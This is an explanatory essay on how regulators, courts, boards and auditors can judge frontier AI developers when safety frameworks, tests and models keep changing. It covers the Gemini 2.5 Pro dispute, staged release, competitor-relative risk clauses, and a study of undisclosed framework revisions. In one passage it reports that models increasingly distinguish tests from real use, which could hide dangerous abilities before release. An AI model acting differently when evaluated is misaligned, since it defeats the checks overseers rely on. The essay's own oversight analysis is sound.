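# Can External Overseers Hold AI Developers Accountable Without Fixed Pre-Deployment Baselines?

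## What is a baseline, and who judges AI developers against one?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model has one. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these frameworks and also keep changing the models they cover, sometimes after public release.

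An external overseer is anyone outside a developer's management who judges its conduct, such as a regulator, court, independent director or auditor. To tell whether a developer did what it promised, an overseer needs a baseline, which is a commitment, test or model version that the developer fixed before release and that the overseer can compare with what came later.

In 2025 a group of British lawmakers tried to hold Google to such a baseline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies had promised to assess the risks of their models before deploying them and to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the assessment. According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to everyone on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety tests. The model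 had no model card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page card on 16 April and added a mention of outside testers on 28 April, without naming them. In August, 60 lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its word, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was among those who had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

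Who was right depends partly on what "deploying" means, and the Seoul text does not define it or set a date for publishing a report on any particular model. Google was using staged release, which means making a model available in steps, for example to staff, then selected users, then the public, with changes between steps. The lawmakers counted the first day of public access as deployment, while Google did not consider the experimental version a full release. The lawmakers evidently saw this gap, because they also asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Their complaint about outside testers is stronger, because Google had promised to explain how governments take part and then declined to answer reporters who asked about this in April. An older promise would have supported the critics' case better. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had pledged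 at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases that advanced the state of the art.

### Three things that have to hold still

This kind of judgement uses a test to compare a model with a promise, so the overseer needs to know which promise, test and model are involved. A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong when any of them changes.

Suppose a developer called Larch publishes a promise in January not to release any model that solves 60 or more of 100 listed laboratory problems until outside experts have spent 200 hours trying, and failing, to get dangerous help from it. In March Larch tests a saved copy of its new model. The copy solves 65 of the problems, and Larch releases it without calling in the experts. Anyone who has the January text and the list of problems, and knows which saved copy Larch tested, can see that Larch broke its promise.

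Suppose that in February Larch replaces "will not release until" in its promise with "will consider". The model still solves 65 problems and Larch still doesn't bring in the experts, but an overseer who reads only the current text would find no breach.

Larch could also keep its promise but change the test. It could replace the 100 problems with harder ones, of which the same model solves 45. Larch may have a good reason for the change, since answers to the old problems could have leaked onto the web and into the training data, in which case a high score would reflect memory more than skill. But an outsider can't compare 45 on the new list with the old limit of 60 unless Larch runs one model on both lists.

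The model can change too. Suppose the March copy solves only 55 problems. Larch trains it for another month, connects it to search tools and releases the result in April with the March score attached. The April model might solve 68, but nobody has run the test on it. Changing a product after testing it is ordinary practice in software, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns that AI systems have no "final version" to validate against.

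Developers can still make changes, because an overseer can work with a moving baseline if the developer records each change well enough for someone to reconstruct the comparison. For a written commitment, the usual records are a changelog, the developer's own list of what changed between two versions, and a redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual change. The important changes in either record are material ones, which alter what a commitment requires, of whom, when or with what consequence. Larch's "will consider" is a material change, unlike a corrected comma. A revision is silent if the developer's own account of it fails to identify a material change, whatever the developer's motive. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that auditors who work from the current text alone inherit every silent change "as the new baseline".

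### From a threat to a release decision

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises by a developer to apply a stated safeguard or stop if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The level of ability at which the promise takes effect is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree to the same commitment, because the sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

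Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could coach an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. His tripwire is the point where a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise would have a substantial chance of success with the model's advice, for instance more than 10 percent. Past that point, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If it cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

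Measuring the "if" is the hard part. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give amateurs the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Researchers could set them comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but such trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but good answers don't establish whether it is near. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly or by withholding tools that a real attacker would have. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it. This is prudent, but a developer can later argue in good faith that a model has passed the trigger score and is still not dangerous.

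Anthropic's first RSP, in effect from 19 September 2023, shows the whole sequence in use (Anthropic, 2023). The company began with two threats: people misusing a model to cause mass harm, and a model copying itself and acting without human control. It then defined thresholds, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASL) modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks, either as it stood or after extra work costing less than 1% of its training. For misuse, Anthropic gave no number and said only that the model would have to "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. An outsider could compare a published score with the 50% threshold, but would have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as "substantially".

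Anthropic undertook to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without any improvement in technique. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level, which a test would detect, and the level it feared. If a model in training reached the warning level just after a test, the next test would come when effective compute had grown about fourfold, so it should catch the model with a factor of 1.5 to spare.

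Under its first framework, Anthropic would pause training and examine the model more closely if a test tripped before the ASL-3 security measures were ready. It could release the model only if leading experts had also attacked it for many dozens of hours on each subject and failed to get information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. The framework also let Anthropic move its own thresholds. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. The board had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic promised to note each change in the document before acting on it.

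Karnofsky expected revision of this kind. He described if-then commitments as prototypes and thought that many of the tests then in use could look ill-conceived after a year or two. His later essay, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), argued for early release and iteration. He also allowed for an escape clause that lets a company drop its promises if a rival that keeps none is close to building a more capable model. An overseer would find it hard to check whether the clause applies, because that depends on the rival's unreleased work, which neither the overseer nor the company invoking the clause can easily inspect.

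### From one framework to twelve

In September 2024, when Karnofsky was writing, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks. Pressure on other companies came from the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 companies agreed on 21 May 2024 to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it mitigated them. In the extreme, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

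Two other sentences in the Seoul text bear on baselines. One is "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The other allows the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided that they tell the public and give their reasons. The signatories therefore promised that others could check on them, but they kept the right to revise what would be checked and did not specify how detailed the explanation of a revision had to be.

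Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six others, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

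The twelve documents differ in how useful they are to an outside overseer. By METR's count, nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, graded all twelve and found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. It also calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, triple the median, which puts the typical framework at about 18%. A commitment can therefore stay unchanged for years and still fail as a baseline, because overseers cannot tell what would violate it.

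### Who does the judging

Regulators have gained a formal role only recently, and the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models use it to show compliance with the AI Act. They must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, which, as Zhu observes, lets the office compare successive versions for itself.

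Courts see the evidence the parties bring, and they can order a company to hand over internal records that outsiders could not otherwise get. They cannot start their own inquiries, and a case often comes long after the disputed release.

A board of directors gets more information than most overseers, and gets it sooner. Anthropic's first RSP required a designated staff member to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. Independent directors can vote for or against weakening a commitment.

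Outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, test models or read a developer's evidence, usually on terms the developer sets. They can publish what they find but cannot stop a release. Some of a developer's evidence comes in a risk report, a periodic document in which the developer argues how large the risk from its models is, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold. Testing has become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

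Public monitors work from what companies publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit whose work Zhu cites, runs a Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' published policies, including changes the companies did not announce. Journalists and campaigners do similar work less systematically and apply pressure mainly through publicity. The lawmakers who wrote to Google also had to rely largely on publicity, because the Seoul commitments were not legally binding.

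## Does release in small steps weaken oversight in principle?

Google defended its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling it experimental, a step on the way to a full release. Developers have argued since 2019 that releasing AI in steps makes it safer, because they learn from each step before taking the next. Critics worry that many small steps can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted all at once.

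### The developers' case

OpenAI set the pattern with GPT-2, a language model that it initially held back for fear of malicious uses. It then released four versions in 2019, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When it released the August version, four research institutions were already studying that version and the unreleased largest one. OpenAI warned that their findings, or malicious use of the August version, could change its plan to release the largest.

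OpenAI now calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and refining the safeguards for the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argued that AI advances through a continuous series of systems, so developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. The post treated GPT-2 as a product of an older view, in which powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap and developers could only practise for it by being extra careful with weak systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting that history. Brundage had a point, since in 2019 OpenAI released, studied and released again, much as it says it does now. But the default has changed. OpenAI kept the larger GPT-2 models back while it looked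 for reasons not to release them, whereas under its later doctrine "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

There is good evidence that developers learn things from use that they would not learn from tests. After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stronger case. The company had let some staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. An overseer who had required only the original tests would also have missed the problem.

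In December 2024 Karnofsky extended this reasoning from models to the rules that govern them, which he thought companies should also release early and revise. He argued that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, that AI companies would not wait that long, and that the realistic alternative to rough commitments was to put off managing the risks until they were much better understood. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since made a similar case to governments, urging them to agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

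### The argument against small steps

The objection has four premises:

1. A developer judges each release against the release before it.
2. Each release adds too little risk to fail that comparison.
3. The additions accumulate.
4. Nobody compares the latest release with the original.

If all four hold, total risk can exceed any limit the developer once accepted, without any decision that an overseer could call a breach.

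Suppose a developer makes ten releases, each 8% riskier than the last, under a rule that no release may be more than 10% riskier than the one it replaces. All ten pass, but the tenth is 1.08<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.16, times as risky as the original model. If the rule instead limited every release to 10% more risk than the original model, the first would pass at 1.08 times the original risk and the second would fail at 1.08<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.166, times.

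Developers sometimes judge a model by its predecessor. Before OpenAI released the final, largest version of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions. The average scores out of ten were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the increase between the last two "seems low" and that this made it more inclined to release the largest model. That model scored 2.8% above the 774-million version but 13.8% above the 355-million version. Credibility does not measure risk, and OpenAI had other reasons for the release, including that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also published all three scores, so anyone could compare the largest model with the 355-million version.

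As written, current frameworks often avoid this problem. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. These baselines don't change when OpenAI releases a new model, so several small steps that add up to a large one would still reach the threshold.

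The weak point is the decision about which models need new safety work. OpenAI's framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release externally. But if OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below the High threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. OpenAI does not specify whether that means an increase since the last full test or since the last variant. If it means since the last variant, small increases could add up to a large one between full tests.

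A developer can also remove the fixed dates from a baseline. The nonprofit SaferAI noted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Google DeepMind had once defined a threshold for AI-driven research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from "2020–2024 rates". The next version of the definition referred only to "historical rates". If AI is already speeding up research, the historical average rises every year, and so does the threshold.

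Capabilities can jump, and a large jump would fail even a comparison with the predecessor, so whether the steps are small enough to pass is partly a matter of luck. Small steps are a different problem because tests may not detect them. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and its successor answers 54, an increase of 8%. If each model gets a fresh set of questions, two equally able models could easily differ by 10 points through chance, so the tester would have no grounds for alarm. After four such steps the score is 68, and a gap of 18 points from the original is hard to put down to chance. Besides being stricter, comparison with the original model can therefore reveal a trend that no single step would show.

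The example of accumulating risk assumes that someone can measure risk on a single scale, that every step multiplies it by the same amount and that nothing reduces it between steps. Advocates of iterative deployment reject the last assumption. If better safeguards cut risk by 8% between releases, each step multiplies it by 1.08 × 0.92, or about 0.994, and after ten steps it is about 6% lower than at the start. Whether an increase is acceptable also depends on the starting risk. Without those safeguards, if the first model had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the tenth would have a chance of about two in a million, which many people would accept. Failing a comparison with the original is a good reason to review a release, but it doesn't show that the release is too dangerous.

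The example is too optimistic in other circumstances. Old models may stay in use beside new ones, so their risks add up, and a developer may be unable to take a step back. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by letting people use a hosted copy. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, and the company lost control of the next step. OpenAI could pause its long-running model in 2026 because only its own staff were using it. Learning by steps also requires mistakes that people can survive and correct. SaferAI pointed out that some harms, such as an attack with an AI-enabled biological weapon, might be irreversible and leave little chance to learn.

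The argument's weakest premise is that nobody looks back at the original model. Even when releases come in small steps, an overseer can keep the first model's results and compare every later model with them. In the example, an overseer who did this would object at the second release, when risk had risen by 17%. If the developer had gone straight to the tenth model, the first chance to object would have come after a rise of 116%. Small steps therefore help an overseer who has a fixed baseline, because they provide more and earlier chances to use it, but they weaken oversight when the developer's latest release becomes the only standard. This happens easily if only the developer holds the old results.

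### When the reference point is a rival

A developer's standard can also change because of what its competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider the risk their models add relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying the framework in September 2026, although it was by then rewriting it, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened,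 it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if all of these conditions hold:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

An outsider could check whether OpenAI made the announcement and examine whatever information it shared. But OpenAI judges the overall risk itself, and the framework does not specify a starting date for measuring any increase. If OpenAI used the clause three times and compared each change only with the one before, the ten-release problem would recur in another form.

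Under section 4.2 of the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is also to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This means the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The section does not repeat the conditions on acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival. OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning.

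Google DeepMind added its clause in version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company published that version in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. The clause, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions". SaferAI found no such provision in version 2.0. It also found that Google DeepMind committed to assessing risk "holistically" and balancing safety with innovation, but did not specify how it would do either.

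Other companies have written similar terms. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Before rewriting its policy in 2026, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

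The argument for these clauses is that a release decision should depend on the difference it makes. If anyone can already get dangerous biological advice from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm but still turn away legitimate researchers. GovAI considers it often appropriate to measure the risk a model adds to a baseline. Its example baselines, however, are people with no AI model or with only those available in 2023, and neither changes when a rival releases a new model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

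This reasoning takes the rivals' conduct as given, but the rivals may be reasoning the same way. Suppose two developers each allow themselves to add 5% to the risk posed by the other's latest model. If they take turns, risk rises by 63% over ten releases, and each can truthfully say that its own releases added very little. A second unprotected model also makes the first harder to deal with, because a government that wanted to remove the danger would have to act against two companies.

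OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival blocks that exchange, since two developers cannot each be more protective than the other. But safeguards could still weaken more slowly. If a newcomer with weak safeguards released a comparable model, every developer with a clause like OpenAI's could relax its own safeguards to just above the newcomer's level, provided it judged that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. The next careless entrant could start the process again.

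Developers don't have to respond to rivals in this way. Although others had released language models larger than GPT-2 by November 2019, OpenAI kept to its original schedule so that the field would have a complete test case of staged release. The stakes and the commercial pressure were much lower then.

A common limit would remove the excuse. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the leading developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. But "relative to people" is a moving reference point, because people working with AI tools can do more each year. The limit would stay fixed only if the developers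 specified which people they meant, with what tools and at what date.

### Telling learning from weakening

A developer learns when it changes a rule because evidence showed the rule was wrong. It weakens a commitment when, without such evidence, it allows the release of a model that the old rule would have stopped. A looser rule could result from either, because the early rule may have been too strict.

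Larch, the hypothetical developer, promised in January to call in outside experts before releasing any model that solved 60 of its 100 laboratory problems. Suppose it raises the limit to 70 while a model that scores 65 is waiting for release. Larch may have learned something from a trial, such as that amateurs using the model did no better in a laboratory than amateurs with a search engine. It could also be trying to skip the expert review. An outsider would want to see the trial, the date it ended and the waiting model's score under the old rule. If Larch also cited a rival's release as a reason, the outsider would need to know which release it meant and what Larch would have required without it.

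Karnofsky suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in early frameworks and more on how often companies revise them, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Frequency of revision is a poor guide, since a company that loosened its rules every three months would score well. The list of open questions is more useful. If Larch had written in January that it did not know whether 60 was the right limit, and described a trial that would settle it, a later change based on that trial would be much easier to believe. Overseers should be more suspicious when a company first raises a question a week before a release and answers it at the same time.

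In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI asked for changelogs that give reasons, and said that unexplained changes are most troubling close to high-stakes releases. Anthropic published extensive reasoning with its 2026 rewrite, so the request is practical. But reasons given one revision at a time have the same limitation as risk measured one release at a time. Larch could defend each of ten changes persuasively and still end up with a rule that it would have rejected in January. To let outsiders see the cumulative change, it would have to report each new model's result under both the January rule and the current one, including whether the January rule would have held the model back.

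## How often do safety frameworks change, and can outsiders tell?

Anyone who wants to report a new model's result under an old rule needs to have kept the old rule and to know how it differs from the new one. *Silent Revision* (September 2026), by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how much of that difference developers disclose. It covers all twelve developers that have published frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions of each framework, commitment by commitment, and then checked each important change against what the developer had told readers about the revision.

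The collection contains 43 framework versions and replacement files. Going by their dates, developers revised a framework once in 2024, eight times in 2025 and ten times between January and early July 2026. Anthropic made eight of these nineteen revisions, including four between 2 April and 8 July 2026. OpenAI had issued one new version since its first framework in December 2023, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had issued none.

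Version numbers don't capture every change. In nine cases a developer changed a file online but kept its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But Meta's version 1.1 contained different commitments by 28 March 2025 than it had in February. Meta had removed the words "match or" from its description of the models the framework covers, which left out models that equal the frontier without exceeding it. It had also changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

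### Counting the changes that matter

Zhu divided each framework into commitments, meaning statements in which a developer takes on a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu then matched commitments across successive versions and classed each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope or strength, how much the developer discloses, who must act, when they must act or what consequence follows.

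A developer weakens a commitment, for instance, by changing "will" to "may" or dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "for example" doesn't count, because the underlying rule still stands. When a developer tightened one part of a commitment and loosened another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

This produced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. xAI published no account of its changes, so its four pairs show how the text changed but can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate. The other eight pairs had a changelog or a prose announcement. For each material change in those pairs, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

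Meta's 2026 revision changed the rule for a model at the "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta recorded the substitution in its changelog in those words, and Zhu coded the change as announced.

Microsoft had promised to explicitly discuss "every six months" how its framework might need to improve. In 2026 it changed this to "at least every twelve months". Its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Someone who read only this entry would know that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled, so Microsoft only partly announced the change.

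OpenAI's revision includes a change that none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions. In its 2023 framework, the company promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The 2025 version has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

Zhu calculates two silent revision rates. The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate does not:

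- strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Google DeepMind updated its safety framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it explained the revision in a six-item list of 358 words. Zhu found 27 material changes, of which the company had announced 14, partly announced 10 and left out 3. The strict rate is 13/27, or 0.48, if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and the lenient rate is 3/27, or 0.11, if they don't.

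Both rates are the lowest of the eight revisions. Most of the changes in this revision made the framework stronger or longer. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened six. But it fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings, so an overseer who read only the list would have thought the revision more favourable than it was.

### What developers disclosed

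Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions. The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval: 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate was 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
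| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The lenient rate is the fairer measure for a regulator who has time to compare both versions, because even a partial announcement can direct them to the right passage. But a journalist or investor who reads only the announcement would miss the substance of nearly two-thirds of the changes. Both rates fell when Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, so developers are better at indicating where a framework has changed than at explaining what happened to each commitment there.

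Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest of the eight, at more than 14,000 words, and explained in detail why the company had loosened commitments that bound it regardless of what its rivals did. Yet it did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, without mentioning the change. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers of the announcement where they had gone. That document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

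The number of separate items in an account seems to matter more than its length. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes and had a strict rate of 86%, while OpenAI listed twelve for 42 and had a rate of 57%. Across all eight revisions, the strict rate had a correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words. Eight revisions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, or to establish that itemised changelogs, at 61%, do better than prose announcements, at 70%.

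A redline avoids this problem because it marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu assigned redlined revisions a silent-change rate of zero and tested this on the move from version 3.0 to 3.1, where the redline marked all five material changes. The changelog and version history that Anthropic published alongside it would alone have left two of the five silent on the strict reading. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they loosen or tighten the rule, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

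SB 53's requirement to justify material changes has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. With so few revisions, the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Which way the changes went

When developers changed existing commitments, they mostly loosened them. Of 306 such changes across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. That count includes some mixed changes, because Zhu's rule was to count those as weakened, but the share is still 70% without them.

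The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If these count as changes, weakenings make up 48% of the total. For example, Meta's 2026 revision weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. Zhu also weights every commitment equally, so replacing "Do not release" counts as much as holding a review less often. The 75% figure shows that existing commitments tended to get weaker, but it can't establish that the frameworks as a whole now offer less protection.

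Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore omitted weakenings and strengthenings at about the same rate, but when they did mention a weakening, they were less likely to make its direction clear. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the fixed dates from its threshold for AI-driven research, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

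Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the one between 70% and 52% would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the test treats every change as independent, but the changes come from only eight revisions, and the same people presumably wrote about all the changes in each. The gap runs in the same direction in every revision except Anthropic's first. If both directions were equally likely, at least seven of the eight revisions would run that way about 3.5% of the time. But some of the seven are weak evidence. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the rates were 77% and 75%, and the second figure is based on four strengthenings.

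Zhu considers two explanations from sociology for why developers are vaguer about weakenings. Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger described how specialisation keeps anyone in an organisation from seeing everything it is doing. On this view, the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest, which would hide strengthenings as often as weakenings. Other sociologists have argued that organisations make themselves look more orderly to outsiders than they are. Zhu thinks this fits the difference in vagueness better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people writing changelogs may just be keener to talk about what they have built. Both explanations could be right, since Vaughan's fits the changes that developers left out altogether, which were split almost evenly between strengthenings and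 weakenings, and the other fits the vague announcements.

### How reliable the counts are

A Claude model first coded the 710 commitments using written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the model's decisions and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model repeated the coding three times without access to the earlier answers, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any repeat differed from the existing code. Fresh copies of the model also recoded those 249, which led to further corrections.

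Rechecking lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because Zhu recoded 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate is safer to quote because the lenient rate depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and the direction of those changes, but only about three-quarters of the time on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.6 for that last question, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Still, the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to the 58% from Zhu's own codes.

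No human other than Zhu coded anything independently, and Zhu wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Repeated runs of related models catch careless errors well but may repeat the same misreadings. Claude is also Anthropic's product, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes behind the disclosure rates. Zhu has published the coding sheet with the wording from both versions, so a sceptic could have people recode a sample without starting from scratch.

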